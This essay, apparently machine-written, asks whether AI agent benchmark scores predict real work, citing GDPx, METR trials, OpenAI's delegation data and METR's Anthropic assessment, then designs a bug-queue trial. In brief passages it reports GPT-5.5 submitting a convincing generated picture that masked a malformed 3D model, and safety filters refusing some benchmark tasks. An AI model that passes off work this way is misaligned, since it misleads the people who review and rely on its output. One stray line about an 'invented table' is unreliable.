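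### When the agent has to find the facts

Results from other work vary widely, partly because testers differ in how much of the job they do before the model starts. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), at OpenAI, built GDPval from the work of professionals in 44 occupations, who had an average of 14 years' experience. Experts compare a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. In 2025, the best models' work was approaching the professionals' in quality, and scores were rising at a roughly steady rate.

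The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects, and human evaluators judge the finished work. *DAYJOB* (2026), which introduces another benchmark of professional work, cites a best result of 2.5% on the index. That is an early figure, so current agents may do much better.

GDPval gives models the facts they need for the job. Transformer noted that models did best when they were given a brief, a dataset and clear requirements, and less well in occupations that involve working out what a client really wants. The research firm SemiAnalysis makes the same criticism of GDPval, and on 2 November 2026 it released GDPx, a benchmark meant to replace GDPval. In one GDPx finance exercise, described by Under30CEO, a fund is buying about 62% of a snack company for $880 million, and the agent has to find the relevant facts in about 2,000 files.

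GDPx covers eleven fields, including software, chip design, biology, security, finance and law, with a default limit of eight hours per task. According to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 12%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra with 9.6%. Every model scored zero in law, and only Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero in finance.

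OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* calls the model state of the art in professional work. A model can be the best available, or close to it, and still fail most of the tasks in a demanding test.

### What a zero means

The zeros in law and finance are hard to interpret, although they seem to match the invented table. Menow's *Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT* explains that some GDPx fields use pass-or-fail grading and others give partial credit, so a pass-or-fail field can show zero even if the agents did much of the work correctly. All eleven fields count equally, and each score is an average over three attempts.

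If an agent has a 90% chance of meeting each requirement of a legal task, and the requirements are independent, it will meet all of them only 12% of the time when there are 20 and 1.5% of the time when there are 40. Artificial Analysis found a similar pattern with AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of long office projects with thousands of scattered source files. The leading model met every criterion on just 3% of the tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. Yet on 60 of the 91 tasks, at least one model met at least half the criteria. Weaker models missed whole files, while stronger ones missed details that could be found only by combining several sources. A busy manager is more likely to overlook a missing detail than a missing file.

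GDPx is also very hard in the fields where agents are supposed to be strong. Since Opus 5.5 scored zero in law and finance, its average over the other nine fields must be about 14.7%. Its low total therefore mostly reflects the difficulty of the whole benchmark rather than a sharp drop outside technical work. Safety filters also lowered some scores in security, biology and alignment, and GPT-6 Astra would rank first if those three fields were excluded.

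The scores of GPT-6 Astra on several tests show how difficult it is to compare fields.

| Test | Work | GPT-6 Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | Large changes to software | 74.1% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Software changes that a maintainer would merge | 42.8% |
| Agents' Last Exam v1.1 | Projects from 55 professional fields | 42.6% |
| MBABench 2.0 | Financial models in spreadsheets | 15.8% |
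| GDPx | Long assignments in eleven fields | 9.6% |

Scores on the two coding tests differ by 31 points, while scores on the harder of them and on Agents' Last Exam are almost the same, so a low score outside coding may simply be due to a harder test. Scores on legal tests also vary widely. The best model gets 0% on GDPx's legal tasks and 46.0% on Snorkel AI's, so neither score measures legal ability in general.

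### Real projects with automatic graders

Agents' Last Exam gives a fuller picture because it covers many fields and grades work in all of them by similar rules. Sun and colleagues asked more than 250 specialists for projects they had already completed, many of which had taken days or weeks. Each project became a task on a virtual computer with the necessary files and software. A program checks the agent's work against the specialist's. Many tasks begin with a minimum requirement. For example, if instructions for a cutting machine would make the tool hit the workpiece, the score is zero, however good the rest of the design is.

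OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 82% on Terminal-Bench but fully completed only 24.0% of the public projects. Early press coverage, such as PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026), gives 26.2%, the figure from the first version of the paper. The agent's average score, which includes partial credit, was higher than its completion rate. On the easiest group of projects, it averaged 64.7% but fully completed 38.1%.

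The same agent completed 23.3% of a subset of tasks that it could attempt by typing commands, as in Terminal-Bench, so unfamiliar graphical programs don't explain the gap. The subset differs from Terminal-Bench in both field and task length, so the comparison doesn't show how much each difference contributes to the gap.

The need for automatic grading also limits which projects the benchmark can include. The designers would reject "design a role-playing game with monsters" because nobody could check the result objectively, but they would accept a request to reproduce an existing game. Much of a manager's or lawyer's work is closer to the first request. Even if an agent succeeded on every project in the benchmark, we still wouldn't know how well it does when professionals disagree about what a good result looks like.

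### Everyday tasks and consistency

AI agents can fail at work that is easy for a person. ShellBench, published in November 2026, tests agents on personal errands that involve emails, calendars, receipts and chats, with some outdated information and phishing messages mixed in. Its makers, who include researchers from Hugging Face, Red Hat and Berkeley, ran every task three times under identical conditions.

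UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, says that GPT-6 Astra did best but succeeded on all three runs in fewer than half of cases. An agent that succeeds in 65% of attempts will succeed on all three runs of a task 27% of the time if attempts are independent, and 65% of the time if it always succeeds on the same tasks.

Some failures had nothing to do with technical difficulty. Across the agents tested, 79.5% of attempts at one task failed to allow for collecting a child from school. In another task, 40.3% recommended duplicate or incorrect bill payments. The manager would be trusting the agent with similar work. About 10% of attempts with broadly correct results still broke at least one safety requirement.

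The harness made a large difference here too. Meta's Muse Wonder Full scored 56% in one harness and 38.1% in another. The researchers didn't test the companies' own consumer products, which may do better or worse.

### Who makes these tests, and how fast scores rise

All of these results come from benchmarks, so they need the same checks as a coding score. Under30CEO reports that SemiAnalysis found human experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time on part of GDPval. Several of the benchmarks' backers also have a financial interest in the results. OpenAI built GDPval, which tests OpenAI's own models. The tasks in GDPx came from 14 start-ups that sell training data to AI companies, and low scores help them sell more of it. Snorkel AI, which sells to AI developers, helps fund Agents' Last Exam.

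Scores on Agents' Last Exam are rising quickly, as they did on SWE-bench. Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026) reported in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had completed 30.6% of the projects. By late November, Gemini 4 Carbon led version 1.1, which has different tasks, with 45.9%. GPT-5.6 Sol scores 30.3% on the new version, almost the same as before, so most of the rise probably reflects better models rather than easier projects. Gemini 4 Carbon leads the next two models by three projects, which is too small a gap to rank them.

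A rise like this needn't come from skill in code. OpenAI featured Agents' Last Exam in its announcement of GPT-5.6, and the developers of *Sage-A1.5* already train on tasks of the same kind. If companies train their models directly on contracts and budgets, the models may well get better at that work. The manager could then infer less about it from a coding score, because two models with equal coding scores could have had very different amounts of practice with contracts.

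## Measuring what happens when AI is used at work

A company that already uses agents can use its own records to measure their value instead of inferring it from a benchmark. After letting the agent work on the billing system for a month, for example, the manager could work out how often the agent finished a job without help, how much faster the developers worked with it (the uplift), or how many more improvements reached customers.

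These numbers can differ a lot. Take a three-hour job that the agent gets right 46% of the time. A developer spends 20 minutes checking each attempt and redoes the job by hand if the attempt is wrong. The average time per job is:

20 + 0.54 × 180 ≈ 117 minutes

The developer works about 1.5 times as fast, even though the agent fails more often than it succeeds. If checking took 90 minutes, the average would be 187 minutes, and the agent would slow the developer down slightly. Even if developers work faster, customers may get no extra improvements if the finance team takes as long as before to approve each change.

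### OpenAI's records of delegated work

Some of the most detailed public records of work delegated to AI come from inside OpenAI. In September 2026, OpenAI explained that it uses an AI classifier to judge whether an agent succeeded at the task a researcher gave it, and groups the tasks by the estimated time a human would need. The published success rates exclude tasks whose outcome was uncertain, so they tend to cover work whose results are fairly easy to check, as benchmarks do.

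In November, OpenAI reported that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success depended heavily on the kind of work.

| Kind of work | Tasks completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring the training of a model | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching a training run | 35% |
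| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the post, is the source of the figures for technical questions and environments. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates for broader categories from August to October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building infrastructure.

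Agents did not do best at writing code in these results, but the ranking may have more to do with the length of the tasks than with the field. A progress report for colleagues might take a person ten minutes, and a new serving system several days.

Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the rise since March may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. For example, suppose agents' success rates stay at 79% on monitoring tasks and 25% on serving-code tasks. If monitoring grows from 10% to 40% of the delegated work and serving code makes up the rest, the overall success rate rises from 30% to 47% without any improvement in the agents.

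OpenAI's September data give a concrete reason for this worry. Between January and August, the use of agents grew notably in technical help and monitoring, the two kinds of work with the highest success rates. Researchers also delegated more long and high-level tasks over the same months, which would have lowered the success rate. Grouping tasks by length reduces the problem, but a three-hour monitoring job can still be much easier than a three-hour coding job.

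The classifier may also accept bad work. According to TechRadar, assignments that look complete can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. Infobae reports that OpenAI researchers complained of "AI slop", low-quality output that they had to review closely before using it on a larger scale.

Counting only the jobs an AI system completes without help leaves out much useful work. OpenAI reported in a September post that a person had intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the previous six months. If an agent fixes a billing fault after a developer corrects one misunderstanding, the job would not be counted, but the agent may have saved the developer most of a day.

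### Naam's comparison with benchmark forecasts

Google DeepMind published a similar chart, covering only one period, when it released Gemini 4 Argon. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses both companies' data to argue that benchmark time horizons badly overstate what agents can do in real work. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

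He compares those figures with the 80% horizons expected from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, using a rule of thumb that the horizon doubles with every five points on the index. The expected horizon is roughly nine hours at OpenAI, 33 times the observed one, and roughly six hours at Google, 41 times the observed one.

The ratios depend partly on this conversion, and an error of five index points would halve or double them. A simpler comparison uses a horizon that METR measured directly. METR's 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview was 3 hours and 6 minutes, about 12 times Naam's figure for OpenAI and 21 times his figure for Google. Some of the difference between these ratios and Naam's should reflect real progress, since the companies' newest models are stronger than Mythos Preview.

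A larger uncertainty is whose working time the hours measure. METR's hours are based on newcomers to the code, who took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on METR's own projects. OpenAI's September post describes its measure only as "the estimated time a human would take". If that person already knows OpenAI's systems, a three-hour task there could count as 15 to 54 hours on METR's scale.

The next table applies Mythos Preview's benchmark curve to OpenAI's tasks under each reading, using the geometric midpoint of each range of task lengths.

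| Estimated human time | OpenAI, March | OpenAI, October | Benchmark curve, if the hours are a newcomer's | Benchmark curve, if the hours are an insider's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | 81% | 27% to 53% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 71% | 17% to 38% |

If OpenAI's estimates refer to newcomers, the agents did about 35 points worse at work than the benchmark curve predicts. If they refer to insiders, the October results are within the predicted range, though still somewhat disappointing because OpenAI's researchers had newer models by then. Naam acknowledges this problem and mentions a gap of up to tenfold between experts and generally skilled programmers. Dividing his ratio of 33 by 5 to 18 leaves a gap of about two to seven times, far smaller than his headline figure.

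Naam did adjust OpenAI's figures for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for errors in the agents' tools, which raised the horizon. He writes that none of his overall conclusions change much with the size of that adjustment. The horizon itself can change considerably, though. A curve through OpenAI's two October rates, with no adjustment, reaches 80% success at about 16 minutes. If 10% of the tasks were impossible for any agent, the same calculation for the remaining tasks would give 26 minutes, and if 20% were impossible, 44 minutes. (That the unadjusted figure matches Naam's adjusted one is partly luck, since two points can't fix a curve precisely. Lowering the success rate on the longer tasks from 35% to 33% would move the 16 minutes to 24.)

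It makes sense to remove requests that nobody could have carried out if the manager wants to measure the model's technical ability. But the manager should leave them in to predict how much the agent will get done on the billing system, because customers will keep sending complaints that nobody can understand at first reading.

Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts did. This argument depends heavily on the choice of 80%. Based on the table's rates for March and October, the 80% horizon grew only from about 13 to 16 minutes, but the 50% horizon grew from about 51 minutes to 2 hours and 13 minutes. The 50% horizon thus doubled roughly every five months, faster than METR's original trend but slower than its latest one.

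Agents at OpenAI seem to have improved quickly at jobs of several hours while remaining unreliable at short ones, although the changing mix of tasks could have produced some of that pattern. Naam's figures are a good reason not to expect 80% success on a three-hour job just because a model has a three-hour benchmark horizon, but they are weaker evidence that benchmarks are wrong by a factor of 33 or 41.

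### METR's trials with developers

A success rate doesn't measure how long people spend writing instructions, waiting and correcting mistakes. To measure that, Becker and colleagues at METR ran a randomised trial in early 2025, whose abstract appears in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in mature open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, a random draw decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

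Before the tasks, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. It increased their time by 19%, but afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Outside experts made worse predictions than the developers did, as economists expected a 39% cut and machine-learning researchers expected 38%.

Becker and colleagues looked at 20 features of the trial that might have caused the slowdown, such as the projects' high quality standards and the developers' limited experience with the tools. They couldn't rule out that the experiment itself had some effect, but the slowdown appeared consistently across their analyses.

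The models in that trial are now several generations old, so the result doesn't describe current tools. The developers also knew their code extremely well, so they had little to gain from a tool that could find its way around a project. Their mistaken beliefs about their own speed are more relevant today. They worked 19% more slowly with AI but felt 20% faster, so a company can't measure how much AI speeds up its staff just by asking them.

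METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, but the developers' choice of tasks caused a problem. Some held back work they expected AI to speed up, because random assignment might have required them to do it without AI. METR (2026) quotes one developer who compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

METR's trial misses the largest gains when developers hold back the tasks on which AI would save them the most time. Suppose AI saves 10% of the time on six of a developer's ten equally long tasks and 70% on the other four. The average saving is 34%, but METR would measure only 10% if the developer kept those four tasks out of the trial.

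METR also notes that many developers now run agents on several tasks at once, so the time from the start to the end of each task is no longer a good measure of speed. Suppose each of two jobs takes an hour by hand, or 90 minutes with an agent. A developer who runs two agents side by side finishes both jobs in 90 minutes instead of two hours, but the trial would record that each job took 50% longer with AI.

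Because of these problems, the follow-up doesn't give a dependable estimate of uplift. METR suggested shorter, more intensive experiments in which developers would be more likely to follow the assignment, and planned to use software to analyse records of developers' sessions with agents.

On 30 November 2026, METR reported a pilot that compared two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and the older Claude Opus 4.6. People worked 1.8 times as fast with Fable 5, so a job that took nine hours with Opus 4.6 would take five. Nobody has to give up AI in such a comparison, so people should be less inclined to hold back their best tasks. But the result doesn't show how much faster people work with Fable 5 than without AI. If Opus 4.6 made someone 1.5 times as fast as working by hand, Fable 5 would make them 2.7 times as fast, but if Opus 4.6 cut their speed by a fifth, the figure would be about 1.4. Because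 this was a pilot, the 1.8 figure will probably change in a larger trial.

### Asking people how much faster they work

Surveys are much cheaper than trials, and they usually produce larger estimates of the gains from AI. METR (2026) asked people who use AI tools in technical work how much faster they completed tasks and, separately, how much more they produced of what they, their team or their leadership would find valuable. Respondents put the gain in speed at about 3 times and the gain in value at 1.4 to 2 times.

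This kind of gap can arise when a developer uses an agent to build a small dashboard in 20 minutes that would have taken a day by hand. The work is much faster, but the developer would never have spent a day on the dashboard, and the team may hardly use it.

Figures from AI companies' own staff are higher and harder to trust. METR (2026) reviewed the section on AI research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It criticised the number of people surveyed, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers.

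Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questions a claim that Claude Mythos Preview made Anthropic's staff four times as productive. The author argues that well-informed employees who had thought carefully would estimate the real speedup at closer to 1.5 times. The author still considers surveys one of the best available ways to track how much AI raises productivity inside AI companies, provided they capture people's considered views.

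The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by October, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said in informal Slack polls that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That was twice the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

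OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. This approach avoids asking people to estimate a speed-up, and being willing to give up so much suggests that they find the tools useful. But the question was hypothetical, and researchers who have reorganised their work around agents might value them highly for that reason alone.

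### More code and more finished products

Even a correct measure of coding speed can mislead a company about its output, because coding is only part of most technical jobs. METR (2026) uses a formula from economics to work out how much a researcher's total output rises when only the coding gets faster:

U = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

U is the overall uplift, β is the share of time the researcher spent coding before AI, and g is how many times faster coding has become. σ describes how easily extra code can replace other work. It is high if a researcher can run 20 experiments instead of thinking hard about which one to run, and zero if each result needs fixed amounts of code and thought. METR doesn't know the right value of σ for AI research, so it tries a range.

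Suppose coding took up half of the researcher's time and is now three times as fast. The formula assumes that the researcher divides the working day optimally both before and after the speedup, so it also determines how much code they will write.

| σ | Code written, compared with before | Total output, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1.5 times | 1.5 times |
| 0.5 | 2.2 times | 1.6 times |
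| Close to 1 | 3.0 times | 1.7 times |
| 2 | 4.5 times | 2.0 times |

In the last row, the researcher writes four and a half times as much code but only doubles the output that matters. In the first row, even infinitely fast coding could at most double the output, because the other half of the work would take as long as before.

Studies of developers' activity can give very different results depending on what they count. A study of 802 developers by He and colleagues found that pull requests reached 2.09 times their baseline. But maintainers reject many agent-written patches, and reviewers have limited time. If a team proposed 2.09 times as many changes but its acceptance rate fell from 80% to 50%, it would merge only about 1.3 times as many as before. Developers may also split their work into smaller pull requests when an agent prepares them.

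Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity, an early stage of the work, by up to 180%, but raised software releases, a late stage, by only 30%. At the top of that range, each release took more than twice as much coding activity as before. Some of the extra activity may have improved the releases, which a count of releases would miss. But the gap also fits METR's formula, since someone still has to test a product, decide that it is ready and support its users. Measuring only coding activity would therefore suggest a far larger benefit than customers would notice.

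OpenAI's internal records contain a similar contrast. Infobae reports that by October each researcher was running the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, up 62% in a month. These figures measure inputs, which a company could increase without any benefit. The number of experiments is a closer measure of results. OpenAI's September post says that researchers were each running more experiments than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, but also that the company had much more computing power to run them on.

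The last thing to measure is how fast OpenAI's models are improving. TechRadar reports that OpenAI's version of the capabilities index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI's index has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. The two indices combine different tests, so the 17% difference between their rates is weak evidence of faster progress. Agents' working time has increased elevenfold since May, but the rate of progress has not increased by nearly as much. Some of the effect may appear only later, when OpenAI finishes models that its agents helped to develop.

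One possible reason is that ideas limit progress, so faster coding can add only so much. According to Infobae, pretraining researchers credited people with all the central ideas they identified behind GPT-6 Astra, while AI models helped put them into practice. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the same group said it developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One researcher said his main idea started to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named, but the pretraining group's accounts suggest that the limit may be starting to loosen.

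### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence that agents can speed up a whole organisation comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. From 12 August to 29 October, METR examined internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the report at length and mentions about 15 interviews with key staff. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors.)

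METR found that scores on Anthropic's own capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3.

The index could have risen faster for other reasons, so METR also tried to estimate how much of the acceleration came from AI. It was confident that Anthropic hadn't simply increased its training compute faster. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that AI use accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, again with a lot of uncertainty. If the causes are additive, AI contributes about 0.7 of the extra 0.9 and everything else about 0.2.

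This result is compatible with OpenAI's modest rates for unsupervised work. Anthropic's staff told METR that most of the acceleration came from using AI as an assistant, and that the AI made few contributions entirely by itself. An assistant that often needs correction can still save time, as in the example of the three-hour job. A doubling of progress is also far below the twelvefold productivity some employees reported, as one would expect if much of their work still depends on slower steps.

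Naam doubts that AI caused so much of the acceleration. He points out that Anthropic was behind its competitors for part of the earlier period, and catching up may be easier than leading. He also cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seemed to explain much of the acceleration. That doesn't directly contradict METR's finding about training computation, because a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments. METR also thinks other causes probably played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025, and lists an unusually slow start as a reason its figure might be too high. If Anthropic's normal rate was 25% higher than the rate METR measured for the earlier period, the later rate would be about 1.5 times the normal one.

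Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. METR acknowledges that readers have to trust its judgement more than they should have to. Its staff saw the full evidence and still disagreed about what it meant.

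There are some reasons to trust that judgement. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that METR takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them. METR also criticised its host, saying that Anthropic's public risk report from August understated the acceleration. According to thezvi, METR's team hadn't expected to find a substantial speed-up.

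The estimate also depends on whether unreleased models are included. A calculation Anthropic published with its Haiku 5.5 model gave an acceleration of 1.7 times, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer internal models. thezvi thinks someone looking only at public models could reasonably have seen one jump, at Mythos Preview, and no lasting change in the rate. The estimate therefore depends heavily on a few recent data points.

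The assessment also measures progress with Anthropic's index, which combines benchmark scores. METR warns that the index may exaggerate improvement because it focuses on tasks with checkable answers. A steady exaggeration would leave the ratio at 1.9, because it would raise the earlier and later rates by the same proportion. If the index overstated progress by 20% only in the past year, perhaps because Anthropic had begun to train more heavily on similar tasks, the true ratio would be about 1.6. The error could also go the other way, since METR saw signs that the index had at times understated the growth in real-world impact.

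Anthropic is an unusually favourable workplace for agents. Its researchers helped create the models, can use versions nobody else has, and work on software and experiments that a computer can often check. A billing team with a public model and a modest budget might gain much less. But it might gain more on some jobs, because most faults in a billing system are ones that some other company has already had to fix, whereas Anthropic's researchers are trying to do things nobody has done before.

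## Designing a study that would show transfer

The manager can find out what an agent would do for the billing team by running a trial on the team's own work. Existing benchmark scores are a poor substitute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that benchmark performance alone doesn't reliably predict how systems behave in the real world, and *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) argues that people rarely validate benchmarks against the outcomes the scores are meant to represent.

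A trial on a few hundred tickets can show whether one agent is good enough for one company's queue, and most companies need to know only that. Researchers who want to show transfer need to show that benchmark scores predict trial results. They need many agents with different scores, because a single agent might do well for reasons unrelated to its score. The steps of this larger study are mostly the same.

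### Choosing the tasks

The manager starts by writing down which work the decision covers. Here it is every ticket about the billing system that reaches the developers, including duplicates, reports of faults already fixed, and complaints that make no sense at first reading. *Silent Commitment Failure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports that NIST guidance from February 2026 distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. A company needs a figure that generalizes to its own work, so it has to define that work. A written definition also prevents anyone from excluding vague tickets after the agent fails on one.

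Next, a random-number generator picks tickets from the live queue as they arrive, before any model or developer has looked at them. If a colleague picked tickets that looked suitable for AI, an easier mix could raise the acceptance rate even if the agent were no better. Every ticket drawn stays in the count, even if the agent refuses it or crashes.

In METR's follow-up trial, developers held some tasks back, and METR thinks that cutting the pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this problem worse. Its November pilot avoided the problem by giving everyone the same task. METR's *Notas de investigación*, the Spanish edition of its research notes, explains that participants had eight hours of working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model. However, a single task can't represent the full range of tasks in a developer's queue.

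The manager should also sort the tickets by how serious a mistake would be, such as by separating those that can change the amount a customer pays. Sorting them by how long they are expected to take is less useful. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* found that agents' success rate on the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index was no lower on projects that take people longer. Models could not transcribe music, which a skilled professional can do quickly, but in minutes they finished some coding and digital art work that would have taken a person hours.

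### Setting up the agent

The model, harness and budget must stay the same throughout the trial. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, 2026) interviewed 16 people who had run studies of how AI access affects human performance. One, working on a cybersecurity study, found that a model refused many more requests after an update and that the earlier version was no longer available. The manager should ask the supplier for a dated version that won't change, and record the instructions, tools and spending limit used with it.

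If the setup is weak, a failure may be poor evidence of what the model can do. For the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety gave the agent up to 24 hours per project, a graphics processor if needed, and more than 30 professional programs. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Claude Fable 5, which costs more to run. A second agent criticised each result as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it until the critic was satisfied or the budget ran out. Fable 5's work was at least as good as the professional's on 15.8% of projects, compared with 2.5% for the best agent when the benchmark first appeared. Both the models and the setup had improved, so the rise doesn't show how much the setup contributed.

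The manager could give the supplier two weeks to tune the agent on old tickets that aren't part of the trial. After that, nobody changes anything.

The agent should also get what a new developer would get: the code, past tickets, the team's notes, a copy of the database without customers' personal details, and someone to ask. Without these, the agent may fail only because it lacks information, such as the existence of a special discount from 2019. But a developer shouldn't tell the agent where the fault is, because finding it is part of the job.

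### Judging the work

The person who normally approves changes to the billing system reviews the agent's work mixed in with the developers' work, without knowing who wrote what. This applies the company's real standard, and the developers' acceptance rate shows how strict that standard is. Someone else removes the names and puts all the changes in the same format. The reviewer also guesses whether the agent or a developer wrote each change. If half the changes come from the agent and the guesses are right much more than half the time, the blinding has failed, and the verdicts may partly reflect the reviewer's opinion of AI.

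An AI judge would be cheaper, but it can accept too many projects from new models. The Center for AI Safety adjusted one until it matched human verdicts on four older agents, then tried it on two newer models. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 18.8% and 8.33%. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could help narrow a list of candidates.

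In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted a convincing picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the picture came from an image generator and the 3D model behind it was malformed. A judge could notice this only by opening the 3D file.

During the trial, someone records every time a person helps the agent. A colleague can answer questions as they would for a new developer, such as which customers have a special contract. Pointing out that the agent is editing the wrong file is a rescue, and a rescued ticket counts as a failure if the study is testing whether the agent can work alone.

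The team then follows each accepted change for eight weeks, long enough to include at least one monthly billing run, and records reversals, outages and complaints. A change can look right in review and still cause the billing run to charge the wrong tax. The team follows the developers' changes in the same way, since some of those will fail too.

### Writing the prediction down first

Before anyone sees a result, the manager writes down what the benchmark score predicts and which results would change the decision. A biology trial shows why this is useful. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. The nonprofit Active Site then gave 153 novices laboratory tasks over eight weeks, randomly assigning each person access to AI models or only the internet.

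Luca Righetti, who helped run the trial, reports in a post for METR (2026) that AI seemed to help with individual steps but had no significant effect on completing the three core tasks together. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts to forecast the result, and it surprised most of them. Without those forecasts, people could have said afterwards that they had always expected the benchmark to mislead.

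In *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026) propose ranking agents by predictive validity, meaning how well their order on known tasks matches their order on new ones. They cite a 149-team industrial maintenance contest. For planning, the public and hidden rankings had a correlation of 0.69 among the 20 teams compared. For carrying out the work, it was −0.13, but with only 13 teams the true value could plausibly be anywhere from −0.64 to 0.45.

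Their paper proposes checking rankings on new tasks of the same kind, on a different type of equipment, and on reworded tasks with irrelevant details added. They write that for the check with similar tasks, "passes are uninformative, failures are damning." They also say what would prove them wrong. For example, they would consider their concern about leaderboards moot if correlations reached 0.85 on at least two of the three checks, and they promise to publish that result. They have not run the full study, and the 0.85 threshold is a matter of judgement, but setting it in advance makes it harder to change later.

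### How many tickets the trial needs

The number of tickets depends mostly on how small a difference the manager needs to detect. To compare acceptance rates p₁ and p₂, with an average of p̄, each group needs about this many:

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% in a two-sided test. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, or an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. For rates of 80% and 70%, the formula gives about 293 tickets per group.

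| Acceptance rates to tell apart | Tickets per group |
|---|---|
| 80% and 50% | 38 |
| 80% and 60% | 81 |
| 80% and 70% | 293 |
| 80% and 75% | 1,094 |

The trial may need fewer tickets if the agent and a developer both attempt every one. Suppose that only the developer's fix is acceptable on 15% of tickets, and only the agent's on 5%. The acceptance rates still differ by 10 points, but about 155 tickets are enough. However, the company pays for each ticket twice.

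Estimating the rate of rare failures takes far more evidence. If the agent causes a serious failure on a share r of tickets, the chance of seeing none in n tickets is (1 − r)ⁿ. With 300 tickets, that chance is 5% when r is about 1%. So after 300 tickets without a serious failure, the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence is still about 1%, or four serious failures a month in a queue of 400 tickets a month. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 tickets without a serious failure.

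### Deciding about the bug queue

Suppose the agent scored 80% on a coding benchmark and the queue receives 400 tickets a month. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) The manager writes down in advance that, if the score carries over, the reviewer should accept about 80% of the agent's fixes. The agent may work alone only if its rate of serious failures, meaning wrong charges to customers or outages, is below 1%.

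Over three months, the team selects 600 tickets at random and randomly assigns half to the agent and half to the developers. To find out what the rejected fixes would have done, the team runs each one on a copy of the system with a past month's invoices.

| Result | Agent | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes accepted at first review | 213 (71%) | 246 (82%) |
| Rejected fixes that would have caused a serious failure | 6 | 2 |
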